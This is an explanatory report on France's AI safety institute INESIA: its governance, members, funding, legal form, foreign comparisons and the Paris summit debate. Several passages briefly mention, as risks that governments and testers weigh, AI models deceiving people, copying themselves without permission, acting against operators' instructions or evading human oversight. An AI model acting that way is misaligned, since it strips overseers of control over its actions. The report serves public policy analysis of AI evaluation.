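# INESIA, France's AI safety institute: criticism, resources and the French safety debate

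## What is INESIA, and what does the SGDSN do in it?

INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) is the French state's institute for evaluating artificial intelligence and studying its security. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. It brings together four existing public bodies. The SGDSN (Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale), which coordinates defence and national security policy under the Prime Minister, steers it with the DGE (Direction générale des entreprises), the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA is the French member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

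An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Most of its work is evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do, how reliably it does it and how it fails. For example, testers might give a model software with a known flaw and count how often it finds the flaw and breaks in. The companies run similar tests, but they have a product to sell, so a government judging whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network will want its own findings.

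Britain, the United States and Singapore announced the first AI safety institutes at the end of 2023, around the time of the first global AI summit, which Britain hosted that November. Twenty-eight countries, including France, agreed at the summit to identify and evaluate the risks of AI, according to *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024), a policy note from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. France did not yet have its own institute.

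### The launch and the official missions

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, said INESIA would "help us to understand intelligence models to build trust", in InDiplomacy's English version of her words. The government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, 2025) also listed INESIA among the means of creating trust and called it "une première en Europe", a first in Europe. Britain had announced its institute more than a year earlier, so the claim holds only if "Europe" means the European Union.

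The economy ministry gave a more practical reason. The state wants AI to transform the economy, and the ministry argued that this requires tools to guarantee AI's security, especially in sensitive sectors such as medicine, education, industry and information. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, relayed this argument in English in *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The same announcement tied the institute to national security. INESIA therefore had both an economic and a security purpose from the start, which partly explains why it has two steering bodies.

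LNE (2025), one of the four members, listed three missions:

- evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models
- securing advanced models
- supporting regulation

INESIA can give regulators technical help, for example with ways to check whether a product complies with the EU's AI Act, but it does not license, inspect or fine anyone itself.

### Why a defence secretariat steers it

The SGDSN works for the Prime Minister, separately from the defence ministry, on security problems that cut across ministries. Its *Rapport d’activité 2023* has chapters on protecting the state, cybersecurity, foreign digital interference and support for intelligence. After the Paris Olympics, it reported on the cybersecurity of the Games, the protection of official communications and the extension of an explosives-detection scheme to private security firms. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 16*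 (2025) records the SGDSN's head, Nicolas Roche, answering the defence committee's questions on the national strategic review in November 2025. The SGDSN is thus a coordinator with a very wide brief rather than a laboratory. Within INESIA, it leads jointly with the DGE, while the members provide the technical skill.

The most concrete reason for the SGDSN's role is probably that it already oversaw ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information), the national cybersecurity agency and one of INESIA's four members. ANSSI has come under the SGDSN since its creation in 2009, and it had grown from 100 staff to 600 by 2021, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. In a presentation of its work, ANSSI also describes itself as the national authority on cyber issues linked to AI.

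The SGDSN's position in the state probably mattered as well. INESIA's members answer to different ministries, and an office under the Prime Minister can convene them more easily than any single ministry could. The subject also favours the SGDSN, because some of the questions that an AI safety institute asks, such as whether a model could help an attacker, are ones on which the state keeps much of its knowledge secret. A year before the launch, Institut Montaigne had proposed that French evaluators brief the security and intelligence services on AI's risks to national security. The President has since moved the subject further towards national security. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, reported that Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026.

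The DGE works on industrial policy and the growth of firms. It has its own reasons to want good evaluations, because a hospital or a manufacturer will more readily buy an AI product if someone competent has tested it.

### The four members and the missing legal structure

Each of the four members brings a skill that it had built up for other purposes.

- ANSSI brings cybersecurity. It certifies digital products and can examine how an attacker might subvert an AI system or steal from it.
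- Inria, the national research institute for computer science, brings researchers. Since late 2023 it has also been the state's programme agency for digital research, with the job of organising work beyond its own laboratories. In that role it launched a €13.5 million programme in September 2026 to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).
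- LNE (Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais), the national measurement and testing laboratory, brings practice in evaluation itself. LNE counted more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, on systems for language, images and robotics.
- PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique) is a pool of technical experts who work for the state's digital regulators. Its presence fits the third mission.

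Most of the 15 years covered by LNE's figure came before today's general-purpose models. In January 2024 Institut Montaigne reviewed the French initiatives then under way, including LNE's evaluation team and ANSSI's certification work. It found that none of them covered testing large foundation models (the general models behind products such as ChatGPT), and that they lacked the people and money to do so.

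INESIA's four members showed they could work together on 7 February 2025, a week after the launch, when ANSSI presented a reference document on the cyber risks of AI systems co-signed by Inria, LNE and PEReN. Two French bodies outside INESIA also signed it, the data protection authority CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD. The armed forces' own AI specialists are therefore not members of the institute, although a defence secretariat, the SGDSN, steers it.

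The government joined the four "without creating a new legal structure", in Campus France's English wording. INESIA has no legal personality. It is a standing arrangement under which public bodies work together and use one name. People who work on INESIA projects are employed by bodies such as Inria or LNE. Money has to pass through the members or through a wider scheme such as France 2030, the state investment plan that supports the institute. INESIA therefore cannot hire, hold a budget or sign a contract with an AI company in its own name, and outside critics have focused on this.

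### "Sécurité" and "sûreté"

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety, which concerns harm a system causes through its own faults or behaviour, from security, which concerns people who attack the system or turn it to hostile use. French also has two words, "sûreté" and "sécurité", but their meanings can swap from one industry to another. In nuclear power, "sûreté" means safety, as in the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, which oversaw the design and operation of reactors. In civil aviation, "sécurité" covers accidents and "sûreté" covers hijackers and bombs. In ordinary speech, "sécurité" covers both safety and security, and road safety is "sécurité routière".

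Writers on AI also use these terms inconsistently. Institut Montaigne followed nuclear usage, translating "AI Safety Institute" as "Institut de Sûreté de l'IA" and listing "sûreté" and cybersecurity as separate things for evaluators to examine. The government chose "sécurité" for INESIA, but English translations of the name vary. LNE and InDiplomacy wrote "AI Evaluation and Security", while Campus France used "security" in one paragraph and "safety" in another.

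The name therefore leaves open whether INESIA covers AI safety broadly or only AI security in the narrow sense. A safety institute would certainly study a model that misled its operators or acted against their instructions without any attacker's involvement, but a narrow security institute might leave that to others. "Sécurité" can mean safety, security or both, so the word alone doesn't show that France chose security over safety. The missions don't settle the question either, since "reliability" sounds like safety and "securing advanced models" could be either. The SGDSN's other work suggests the narrow sense, while INESIA's membership of a network of safety institutes suggests the broad one.

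### The designs that came before

Institut Montaigne first made recommendations in this direction in April 2023, in a note on safe and trustworthy AI. It returned to the subject at length in January 2024, when three other countries had already announced institutes, and said France was late. Milo Rignell, who wrote the 2024 paper, consulted widely, and the acknowledgements name the national coordinator for AI, staff of Inria and the DGE, and researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. The think tank, which was calling for a regulator, counts Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its corporate members.

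The first of the plan's two steps was an evaluation centre, which the government was to set up in the first half of 2024 without waiting for a law. The centre would test the most capable foundation models, using the pre-release access that some governments had obtained from the big companies at the British summit. It would coordinate French work on technical standards, because European standards would determine in practice how companies complied with the AI Act. It would also help French AI companies with that compliance and take on part of the cost.

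Institut Montaigne suggested LNE as coordinator. LNE already had about 15 people working on AI evaluation, and it resembled NIST, the American standards body that was to host the US institute. Researchers from Inria, CNRS (the national research centre) and CEA-List (a technology institute of the atomic energy commission) would form a network around it. The proposed centre would need lasting funds for at least 10 full-time posts to support companies and another 40 to 50 for evaluation teams.

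In the second step, parliament would turn the centre into an independent authority. The authority would inherit the centre's staff and tasks and would also supervise general-purpose AI directly. Institut Montaigne gave the example of nuclear safety, where France had an independent regulator with €68 million a year and a separate institute for research and technical assessment with €288 million. The two merged in January 2025. Institut Montaigne argued that the respect both bodies enjoyed abroad showed that the state can create a framework of trust in which an industry innovates safely, though it granted that the comparison with AI was limited.

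In January 2024, the CSNP, a commission of members of parliament and outside experts that advises on digital policy, also recommended an independent national authority for AI and an international treaty on AI (CSNP, 2024).

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, France adopted the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI, which backed the creation of AI safety institutes and left their legal form to each government. The ministry's announcement of INESIA, as Campus France reported it, referred to that declaration. A plan also took shape in 2024 for a French evaluation centre around Inria, a research institute, and LNE, a testing laboratory. This was close to the think tank's first step, which had the same two bodies at its core. INESIA kept both, added ANSSI and PEReN, and put the SGDSN and the DGE above all four.

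| | Evaluation centre, as Institut Montaigne proposed it | Authority, as Institut Montaigne proposed it | INESIA in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of an existing body, with LNE as the candidate | Independent authority with its own law | No new legal structure |
| Leadership | LNE as coordinator | Independent of the government | SGDSN and DGE |
| Work on models | Tests of the most capable foundation models | The same | Evaluation of AI models; securing of advanced models |
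| Role in regulation | Standards, and help for companies with compliance | The same, plus direct supervision of general-purpose AI | Support for regulation |
| Staff | 50 to 60 full-time posts | The centre's staff | Employees of the four members |

In legal form, INESIA is closer to the first step than the table may suggest. Institut Montaigne said it did not want another public body, and it planned to gather scattered expertise inside an existing organisation. But it wanted that organisation to act as host, with posts set aside for the work, whereas INESIA has four members and none of them is the host.

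Institut Montaigne's proposal and INESIA differ most in their independence from the government. Institut Montaigne argued that governments have their own interest in staying at the forefront of AI. If faster progress meant growing risks, a government might be tempted to play down those risks and spend less on evaluating them. Institut Montaigne therefore thought an independent authority suited AI better than an agency attached to the government, citing ANSSI as an example of the latter. A year later, the government made ANSSI a member of INESIA and had the SGDSN, which oversees ANSSI, lead the institute jointly with a directorate of the economy ministry.

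## Does INESIA have the status, money and staff that its task needs?

INESIA probably has too few people for its task, and five months after its launch the government had committed none of the money it had planned for the institute. The lack of legal personality makes INESIA's work harder, but it matters less than it might seem, because comparable institutes abroad lack it too.

### Criticism of INESIA itself

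Published criticism that names INESIA seems scarce. The one detailed case is in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle*, a November 2025 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. The report covers the whole national AI strategy since 2018 and deals with INESIA in a few lines.

The most important of those lines, in a budget table, shows that the government had programmed €36 million for INESIA under France 2030. By 30 June 2025 it had paid none of this money and had not committed to pay any of it to anyone. Nor had it chosen an operator, the body that runs a France 2030 scheme and handles its money (often Bpifrance, the public investment bank). It had committed the full amount for the other six schemes in the table, a total of €185 million.

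The zero in June 2025 is evidence of a slow start, but it doesn't show what happened afterwards. Other schemes in the same table also started slowly. Seven months passed between the announcement of DeepGreen, a software platform for AI that runs inside devices, and its first commitment of money. For a group of test facilities for sectors such as health and farming, the gap was 20 months. Across the strategy's whole second phase, the state had used only 35% of the money by the same date.

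The Cour des comptes also listed INESIA among the initiatives that the government should "concrétiser" (make concrete). Its judges approved that wording in October 2025, eight months after the launch, so they evidently thought that much of the institute was not yet in place.

The court mentioned INESIA's lack of a new legal structure without criticising it, in a passage on France's lead in trustworthy AI. Institut Montaigne argued for a different design, an independent authority, but it did so a year before the launch and so was not assessing INESIA. The case against INESIA's status is based mostly on reasoning about what a testing body needs, and much less on published evidence that the arrangement has failed.

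### Complaints about French AI governance in general

Auditors and senators have written far more about how France runs AI policy as a whole than about INESIA. The Cour des comptes found the governance of the AI strategy complex in its first two phases. It recommended replacing the national AI coordinator's office with a secretariat-general for AI attached to the Prime Minister. The secretariat would have a budget, authority over the bodies involved and a proper team, drawn from existing posts elsewhere in the state. It could help INESIA indirectly by settling disagreements between the SGDSN and the DGE.

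*L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report on AI in business published in April 2026, found that nobody had steered the national AI strategy between July 2025, when the national AI coordinator left, and March 2026, when a successor arrived (Michallet and Garnier, 2026). The two senators called this surprising for a national priority. The vacancy began just after the audit court's cut-off date, when someone should have been turning INESIA's €36 million into contracts. It may have slowed that work, but the SGDSN and the DGE lead INESIA, and the senators do not link the vacancy to the institute.

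Michallet and Garnier also criticised the government's plan for enforcing the EU's AI Act, which they found "particulièrement complexe". The plan gives the work to existing authorities according to their field:

- The audiovisual regulator, the data protection authority and the consumer protection directorate would share the enforcement of the Act's bans.
- Regulators that already supervise a product would also supervise the AI in it.
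- The consumer protection directorate would coordinate daily work, and the DGE would coordinate strategy.
- ANSSI and PEReN would form a shared pool of technical experts to support the rest.

The Assemblée nationale had not yet examined the bill when the senators reported. The last item matters most for INESIA because it would give two of its four members another demanding job.

A third complaint concerns the state's own use of AI, for example to summarise documents or detect fraud, which is further from INESIA's work than testing models for danger. In July 2026 three state inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), reported that each administration was experimenting with AI within its own means, without coordinating or really pooling their efforts.

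### The money and people that can be counted

The AI evaluation team at LNE, the INESIA member that specialises in testing, had fifteen engineers and PhDs in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Agnes Delaborde* (2025), a conference profile of the team's head. PhD students, postdocs and trainees regularly join them. Institut Montaigne counted about the same number in January 2024, so the team had apparently not grown by the time INESIA was three months old. It was also far short of the 50 to 60 posts in the think tank's plan. INESIA's total staff is larger, since Inria, ANSSI and PEReN also contribute people.

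Inria's €13.5 million programme to evaluate AI is the largest known funding for work close to INESIA's mission that has got past the planning stage. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy head for science, told a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that evaluating models and their security was now INESIA's business, and that INESIA was contributing to an evaluation programme that Inria's programme agency had just launched (Opecst, *Où va l'IA*, 2026). This is presumably the programme that Inria announced publicly in September. Inria runs it, and LaLIST described it as part of France 2030.

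The SGDSN has much more money, but little of it can be for AI testing. *Un budget 2026 en hausse face aux cyberattaques et menaces hybrides*, by senators Cadic and Vallet, puts its total in the draft 2026 budget at €318 million, €23 million more than in 2025. Staff costs take €104 million. Apart from staff, ANSSI gets €27 million, the operator of the state's classified networks gets €29 million, and Viginum, which tracks foreign interference online, gets under €3 million. The remaining €155 million goes to the SGDSN's other work, including technical capabilities that several ministries share. The breakdown has no separate line for INESIA.

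ANSSI is growing too slowly to free many people to test AI models. Its posts were to rise by 12, from 656 at the start of 2025 to 668 in 2026. Cadic and Vallet tied the increase to new cybersecurity duties, mainly from a national strategy and a European directive that will bring many more organisations under the agency's supervision. In 2024 ANSSI received 4,386 reports of security events, 15% more than the year before.

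It would be a mistake to add these sums up and call the result INESIA's budget:

- The €36 million is a plan covering an unstated number of years, the €13.5 million is the size of one research programme, and the €318 million is a single year's spending.
- The €13.5 million may be part of the €36 million. If so, more than a third of INESIA's planned money had found a use by September 2026. If not, the two are separate.
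- ANSSI's money is already inside the SGDSN's total, and nearly all of both serves other purposes.

ANSSI also seems to be under pressure in AI evaluation itself. In August 2026 it issued a tender for an outside review, for a working group called Sepia, of its approach to the AI evaluations it will have to carry out, as reported in La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). The newspaper described the agency as in heavy demand to assess products and systems that contain AI. The tender suggests that a year and a half after INESIA's launch, one of its strongest members was still settling how to evaluate AI and wanted some outside help. This isn't proof of incompetence, since a careful agency might well want a new method checked.

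### What legal personality would change

The government could give INESIA legal personality by making it a public establishment, like Inria and LNE, or a public interest group, which several public bodies set up together by agreement. This would affect its money, staff, contracts and leadership in different ways.

At present, the government sets aside a sum and picks an operator, which signs an agreement with an institution such as Inria. Inria then hires people or buys computing time under its own rules. With legal personality, INESIA could receive the money itself, and Parliament could vote it an annual grant and check how INESIA spent it. But France 2030 money would still have needed an operator, so legal personality alone would not have removed the obstacle that the audit court found in June 2025.

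A body can also have its own budget line without legal personality. Viginum, a service inside the SGDSN with about 60 staff in 2025, has its own line in the senators' breakdown. Legal personality doesn't guarantee money, though. Acyma, the public interest group that helps victims of cyberattacks, has legal personality. It received 420,000 requests for help in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023, but Cadic and Vallet found that its €845,000 grant from ANSSI had not changed since 2017.

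Legal personality would let INESIA advertise posts, sign employment contracts and build a team whose only job was testing models. At present, a member body may later need its testers for other work. Pay would remain a problem, because AI companies want the same people and can offer them far more, and the finance ministry limits pay and staff numbers in public establishments too. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2026) records Emmanuel Marcovitch, a senior member of the audit court, describing efforts to align the state's digital pay scales to attract people whom private firms also want. Marcovitch thought mass recruitment of highly qualified staff unrealistic given the state's finances, but he was talking about the state's IT systems, which need far more people than the few dozen good evaluators a testing institute would need.

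Legal personality would probably help INESIA most in its contracts with AI companies. To test a model before its release, an evaluator needs early access, sometimes to a version with weaker safeguards, and permission to report what it finds. The company wants confidentiality, secure computers and someone to hold responsible for a leak. If the company signs with Inria, the agreement also has to cover any staff of ANSSI, LNE and PEReN who will see the model or the results. An agreement with INESIA itself would be simpler and quicker. The company could still refuse, because legal personality would not give INESIA the power to demand a model.

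Legal personality would also normally bring a board and a director, whom parliament could question about late funding or missing results. INESIA's two steering bodies share that responsibility, and each has many other duties. But the government could appoint one director with a clear mandate now, without creating a legal person. ANSSI is legally just a service of the state, and it has a director-general, hundreds of staff and a budget.

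### How other institutes are set up

The foreign figures below come from the governments themselves and date mostly from 2024 and 2025. Some have probably changed since then, but they are good enough to compare scale.

| Institute | Status | Budget | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Directorate of the science and technology ministry | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements with companies, including tests before release |
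| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of NIST | $10 million from Congress for 2024 | A team within NIST | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Part of the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | Ministry staff, plus research through two partner bodies | Mainly joint tests with other institutes |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Part of IPA, a public technology agency | Comes through IPA | IPA staff and officials on loan | Mainly joint tests with other institutes |
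| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Comes from the Commission's budget | More than 125 | Legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| France: INESIA | Four member bodies, no legal structure | €36 million programmed, none committed by June 2025 | Employees of the members | Any agreement has to go through a member or the state |

None of these bodies is a legal person, but the American and British ones each have a host institution, and INESIA does not. NIST can sign contracts for the American centre, hire its staff and answer to Congress for it. The British ministry plays the same role for the British institute.

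INESIA's planned €36 million over five years would come to about €7 million a year, which is close to the Canadian figure and not far below the American one. Britain spends roughly twice that whole €36 million on its institute every year. The planned money may be enough, once it arrives, if France wants an institute like Canada's, but it would not pay for one like Britain's.

Britain's spending pays for work that smaller institutes can't easily match. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, gives an example. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and rated it the most capable model at cyberattacks it had examined. OpenAI afterwards limited access to accredited cyber defenders. It is unclear whether the test caused that decision, but Britain had its own evidence about the model when it was useful.

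Access depends on more than money. The American centre got its agreements on a small budget, helped by the companies being American. The EU AI Office can now rely on law, and France benefits from that as a member state. A French institute might therefore get further by lending its testers to the AI Office than by negotiating with each company alone.

### The case for the existing arrangement

The best argument for INESIA's design is that the four bodies already had the skills. LNE has long experience of measuring AI systems, and SCAI lists work on farm, industrial and medical robots as well as on language. The Cour des comptes found that France had won a part in all five EU calls for AI test facilities, and was coordinating the only project to prepare EU structures for checking AI products against the AI Act. A new institute would have had to hire these experts from their current employers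 or start without them. But testing a surgical robot is quite different from testing whether a general-purpose model can plan a cyberattack, so the existing expertise covers only part of the task.

Joining existing bodies under one name was also faster than creating a new public body, which needs legal texts, a board, premises and transfers of staff, and could easily have taken a year or more. It gave the government an institute before the Paris summit and a place in the international network, in which, Campus France reported, the government wanted to "play a full role". The Cour des comptes noted that France was the only EU country in that network and the only one setting up such an institute. However, the launch was quick mainly because the government postponed the difficult steps, including choosing an operator for the money.

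The arrangement also saves money, since INESIA needs no separate payroll, accounts department or headquarters. This matters because the state has repeatedly spent less on AI than it planned. It committed about €280 million a year from 2023 to 2025, against an original plan of €520 million, and the Cour des comptes found that the funding announced for the next phase was well below even the lower figure. With funding this tight, a new legal body might have had very few testers.

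Finally, the design avoids duplication. A fifth body would have competed with the four members for the same specialists, and the three inspectorates' complaint that administrations work separately if anything supports pooling people as INESIA does. But pooling works only if the members can spare the people. ANSSI is in heavy demand and has a directive to apply, and under the government's plan ANSSI and PEReN would also have to support every regulator that enforces the AI Act. INESIA would get their specialists' time only once those duties were done, unless someone reserved posts for it.

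## Did France put innovation before frontier risks at the Paris summit?

France largely did put innovation before frontier risks. The declaration it drafted for the AI Action Summit left out nearly everything governments had written about severe risks at the two previous summits, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment at the event. But innovation explains only part of the change, because France also gave a lot of attention to inequality, work and the environment. Some safety work also continued outside the declaration.

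### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris compared

At the British summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that companies building unusually powerful models had a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, including through testing and evaluation.

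Governments became more specific at Seoul in May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the texts they agreed. Ministers from 27 countries, including France, described two ways a model could pose severe risks. It could help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of such models. They also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The British government said in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds.

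Sixteen companies made their own promises at Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each agreed to publish the level at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They were to release these details before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

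The Paris declaration, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They named nothing else as a risk. The words "frontier", "severe", "catastrophic" and "testing" do not appear, nor does any mention of thresholds or of whether the companies had kept their commitments.

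| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or not | Help with chemical or biological weapons; escape from human oversight | None named |
| Testing | Developers should test and evaluate powerful models | Governments to promote outside evaluations and work on common testing guidelines | Not mentioned |
| Companies | Strong responsibility for safety | Sixteen companies promise safety frameworks with limits on risk | Earlier voluntary commitments noted |
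| Planned work | Shared research on frontier safety | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | Information integrity and transparency |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

Governments had already widened the agenda before the Paris summit. At Seoul, they put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as three related goals, but they kept several detailed paragraphs on safety, which the Paris signatories did not. Work on companies' safety commitments also continued. More organisations joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

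### What France offered instead

The largest sum announced for France was €109 billion, mostly for data centres. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told deputies on 18 March 2025 that this included a €50 billion Franco-Emirati project and others by the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack, with a combined power of 3 to 4 gigawatts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). The European Commission's president announced a further €200 billion for the EU, a quarter of it public money.

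According to Chappaz, the state planned to spend €360 million on nine centres of excellence, which are to help train 100,000 people in AI by 2030. That is ten times the €36 million planned for INESIA, its institute for testing AI. Comparing these two public budgets is fairer than comparing INESIA's with the €109 billion, which would be misleading because that sum is private.

Much of the rest had little to do with helping companies to grow:

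- Governments and companies backed Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial €400 million. It is to pay for projects such as tools for building open models, which anyone can use and adapt.
- France started a coalition for sustainable AI with two UN agencies. It has about a hundred members, and one of its aims is to encourage smaller models that use less energy.
- The International Energy Agency was to run an observatory of AI's energy use.
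- Some participants adopted separate texts on AI at work and on keeping human control over weapons that use AI.

The signatories of the main declaration also wanted to avoid "market concentration", a goal the largest AI companies were unlikely to have asked for. "Innovation-first" is therefore a rather poor description of the declaration, though it fits the investment announcements well.

Safety was a small part of the preparations. A working group on governance, with 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, met for seven months before the summit. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote that the group had mapped safety frameworks along with technical standards, ethics guidelines and public policies.

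### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Laetitia Saint-Paul, the deputy who chaired the March hearing, said the United States wanted to keep its lead at any cost and Britain wanted to leave itself room to progress. This was a French interpretation of their motives. The two governments' own explanations differed from hers and were nearly opposite to each other.

Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, but its stated objection overlaps with that of the safety critics. A declaration with more on severe risks might have won Britain's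 signature, but it would have made an American one even less likely.

Chappaz replied that Britain had been closely involved in the preparations and that France still hoped to win it over. She called the summit a diplomatic success despite the two refusals. Another deputy, from the President's party, told the same hearing that about a hundred countries had signed, which was roughly the number that had attended.

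### The case against the summit

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to match a country of highly intelligent people within a few years, and thought international discussion was moving much too slowly to keep pace. He welcomed the companies' safety plans but wanted governments to enforce openness about them and help measure the dangers. Yoshua Bengio also said that world leaders had missed a chance to take the risks seriously. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, published less than two weeks before the summit.

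People can accept the critics' argument even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Companies are quickly building more capable models and testing them themselves, under promises that nobody can enforce. Only governments can make those promises binding or check the results. Heads of government and heads of AI companies seldom meet, so each summit matters, and the ministers at Seoul had set Paris as the date for proposals on thresholds. On this view, France not only chose different topics but also missed a deadline it had agreed to.

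*Introduction to French AI Policy*, a mid-2024 post by someone then working with the French government on AI governance, concluded that none of the five people leading the summit's themes seemed to expect catastrophic risks from AI in the coming years, and that some had publicly opposed such concerns. The writer feared that the summit would lose much of its focus on safety unless someone put it back on the agenda, and the declaration confirmed that fear.

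The critics' case is weaker on what France could have achieved, because the American government had changed three weeks before the summit and would probably have refused any text on thresholds. But France could have published proposals on thresholds without everyone's agreement, just as it issued the governance statement with India alone.

### The case for it

Chappaz told the deputies that France had wanted a very broad summit and had aimed to invite countries from all over the world, not only those that develop the well-known models. She argued that the technology was too important to leave to a few large companies. The UN Secretary-General made a similar point in a speech, warning against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

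France got about twice as many countries to sign as at Bletchley, including China, which had not joined the ministers' statement at Seoul. Getting this wider support required a vaguer text, which was not binding. EU governments had approved it by 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), so there was little room to strengthen it once the leaders arrived.

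A second defence is that talk of distant disasters draws attention away from present harms. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) made this argument just before the summit in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, a study for Ifri, a French international relations think tank that had no part in organising the summit. She wrote that the digital giants urge people to focus on "sometimes outlandish long-term threats", which hides nearer problems such as intellectual property and tax. She also acknowledged that the calls for oversight came directly from people who took such threats seriously.

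This is a good reason to discuss present harms but a poor one for dropping the severe ones, since the Bletchley signatories had addressed both. Some of the severe risks were not remote. By 2026 the British institute was testing models with serious skill at cyberattacks. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes listed the use of AI to make new nuclear, biological or chemical weapons among the harms the state had to fight, alongside scams and disinformation.

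The third defence is that Europe's AI industry lags behind. One deputy at the March hearing cited a Stanford count of the most advanced AI tools, with 61 from the United States, 21 from Europe and 15 from China. Chappaz said that Europe had to build AI, not just consume or regulate it. A week later she told the defence committee that European providers had only 13% of the cloud market, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). The lag is real, and a country with strong AI companies has more say in how they behave, but this doesn't explain why France could not promote innovation and address frontier risks together. Britain also trails far behind the United States in AI, and it pays for a much larger safety institute than France has planned.

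Chappaz said that the summit had put "sécurité" at the heart of the discussion even though it was no longer called a safety summit. That emphasis is hard to find in the declaration. But she was answering a question about terrorism and organised crime, and her claim is easier to defend if she meant the word in its narrow sense of security.

She also said in that answer that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its uses are. The French government and its critics probably disagree most deeply on this point. If the danger lies in uses, the state can regulate hospitals, employers or political campaigns and leave the models alone. But in Seoul, France had signed a statement that a severe risk could come from a model's own "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Someone has to test the model for that risk, because rules on uses would not catch a model doing something that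 no user had asked for.

The Cour des comptes called the summit a success that confirmed France's leading role on the international scene. It cited the representatives of more than 100 countries, the declaration, the other texts and the investment announcements, which are sensible measures of a diplomatic event. It also noted that the United States and Britain had not signed the declaration, but still judged the summit a success. The auditors did not examine whether the summit had made AI safer, so they did not address Amodei's or Bengio's criticisms. They also asked the government to carry out the commitments it had made at the summit.

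### The argument had started in France a year earlier

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up an AI Commission in September 2023 to advise the government. Its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who later organised the Paris summit as Macron's special envoy. Its members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, a founder of Mistral AI, both well-known sceptics about catastrophic risk. Another member, Cédric O, was a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral and worked to loosen the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Martin Tisné, also a member, later led the summit's work on AI in the public interest.

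The Commission published 25 recommendations in March 2024, mainly on training, research and computing power. It said France was in a race against time. According to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, it thought most fears about AI were overblown and compared them to earlier fears of electricity and trains. It also supported open models, arguing that current ones did not make biological attacks easier.

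Some of the Commission's ideas were visible at the summit. For example, the Commission had asked for a €10 billion investment fund. The government rejected the fund, but in February 2025 it announced support of the same size through Bpifrance.

The most detailed criticism of the Commission is *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, an unsigned draft. It may be the reply to the Commission that the campaign group PauseAI France was writing in mid-2024. The draft accuses the Commission of ignoring expert warnings without giving reasons, leaving out the whole field of AI safety and playing down risks to jobs and cybersecurity. It also complains that the Commission had no AI safety experts and many members from industry. Its demands include new members, an urgent consultation with safety experts and an addendum on the missing risks.

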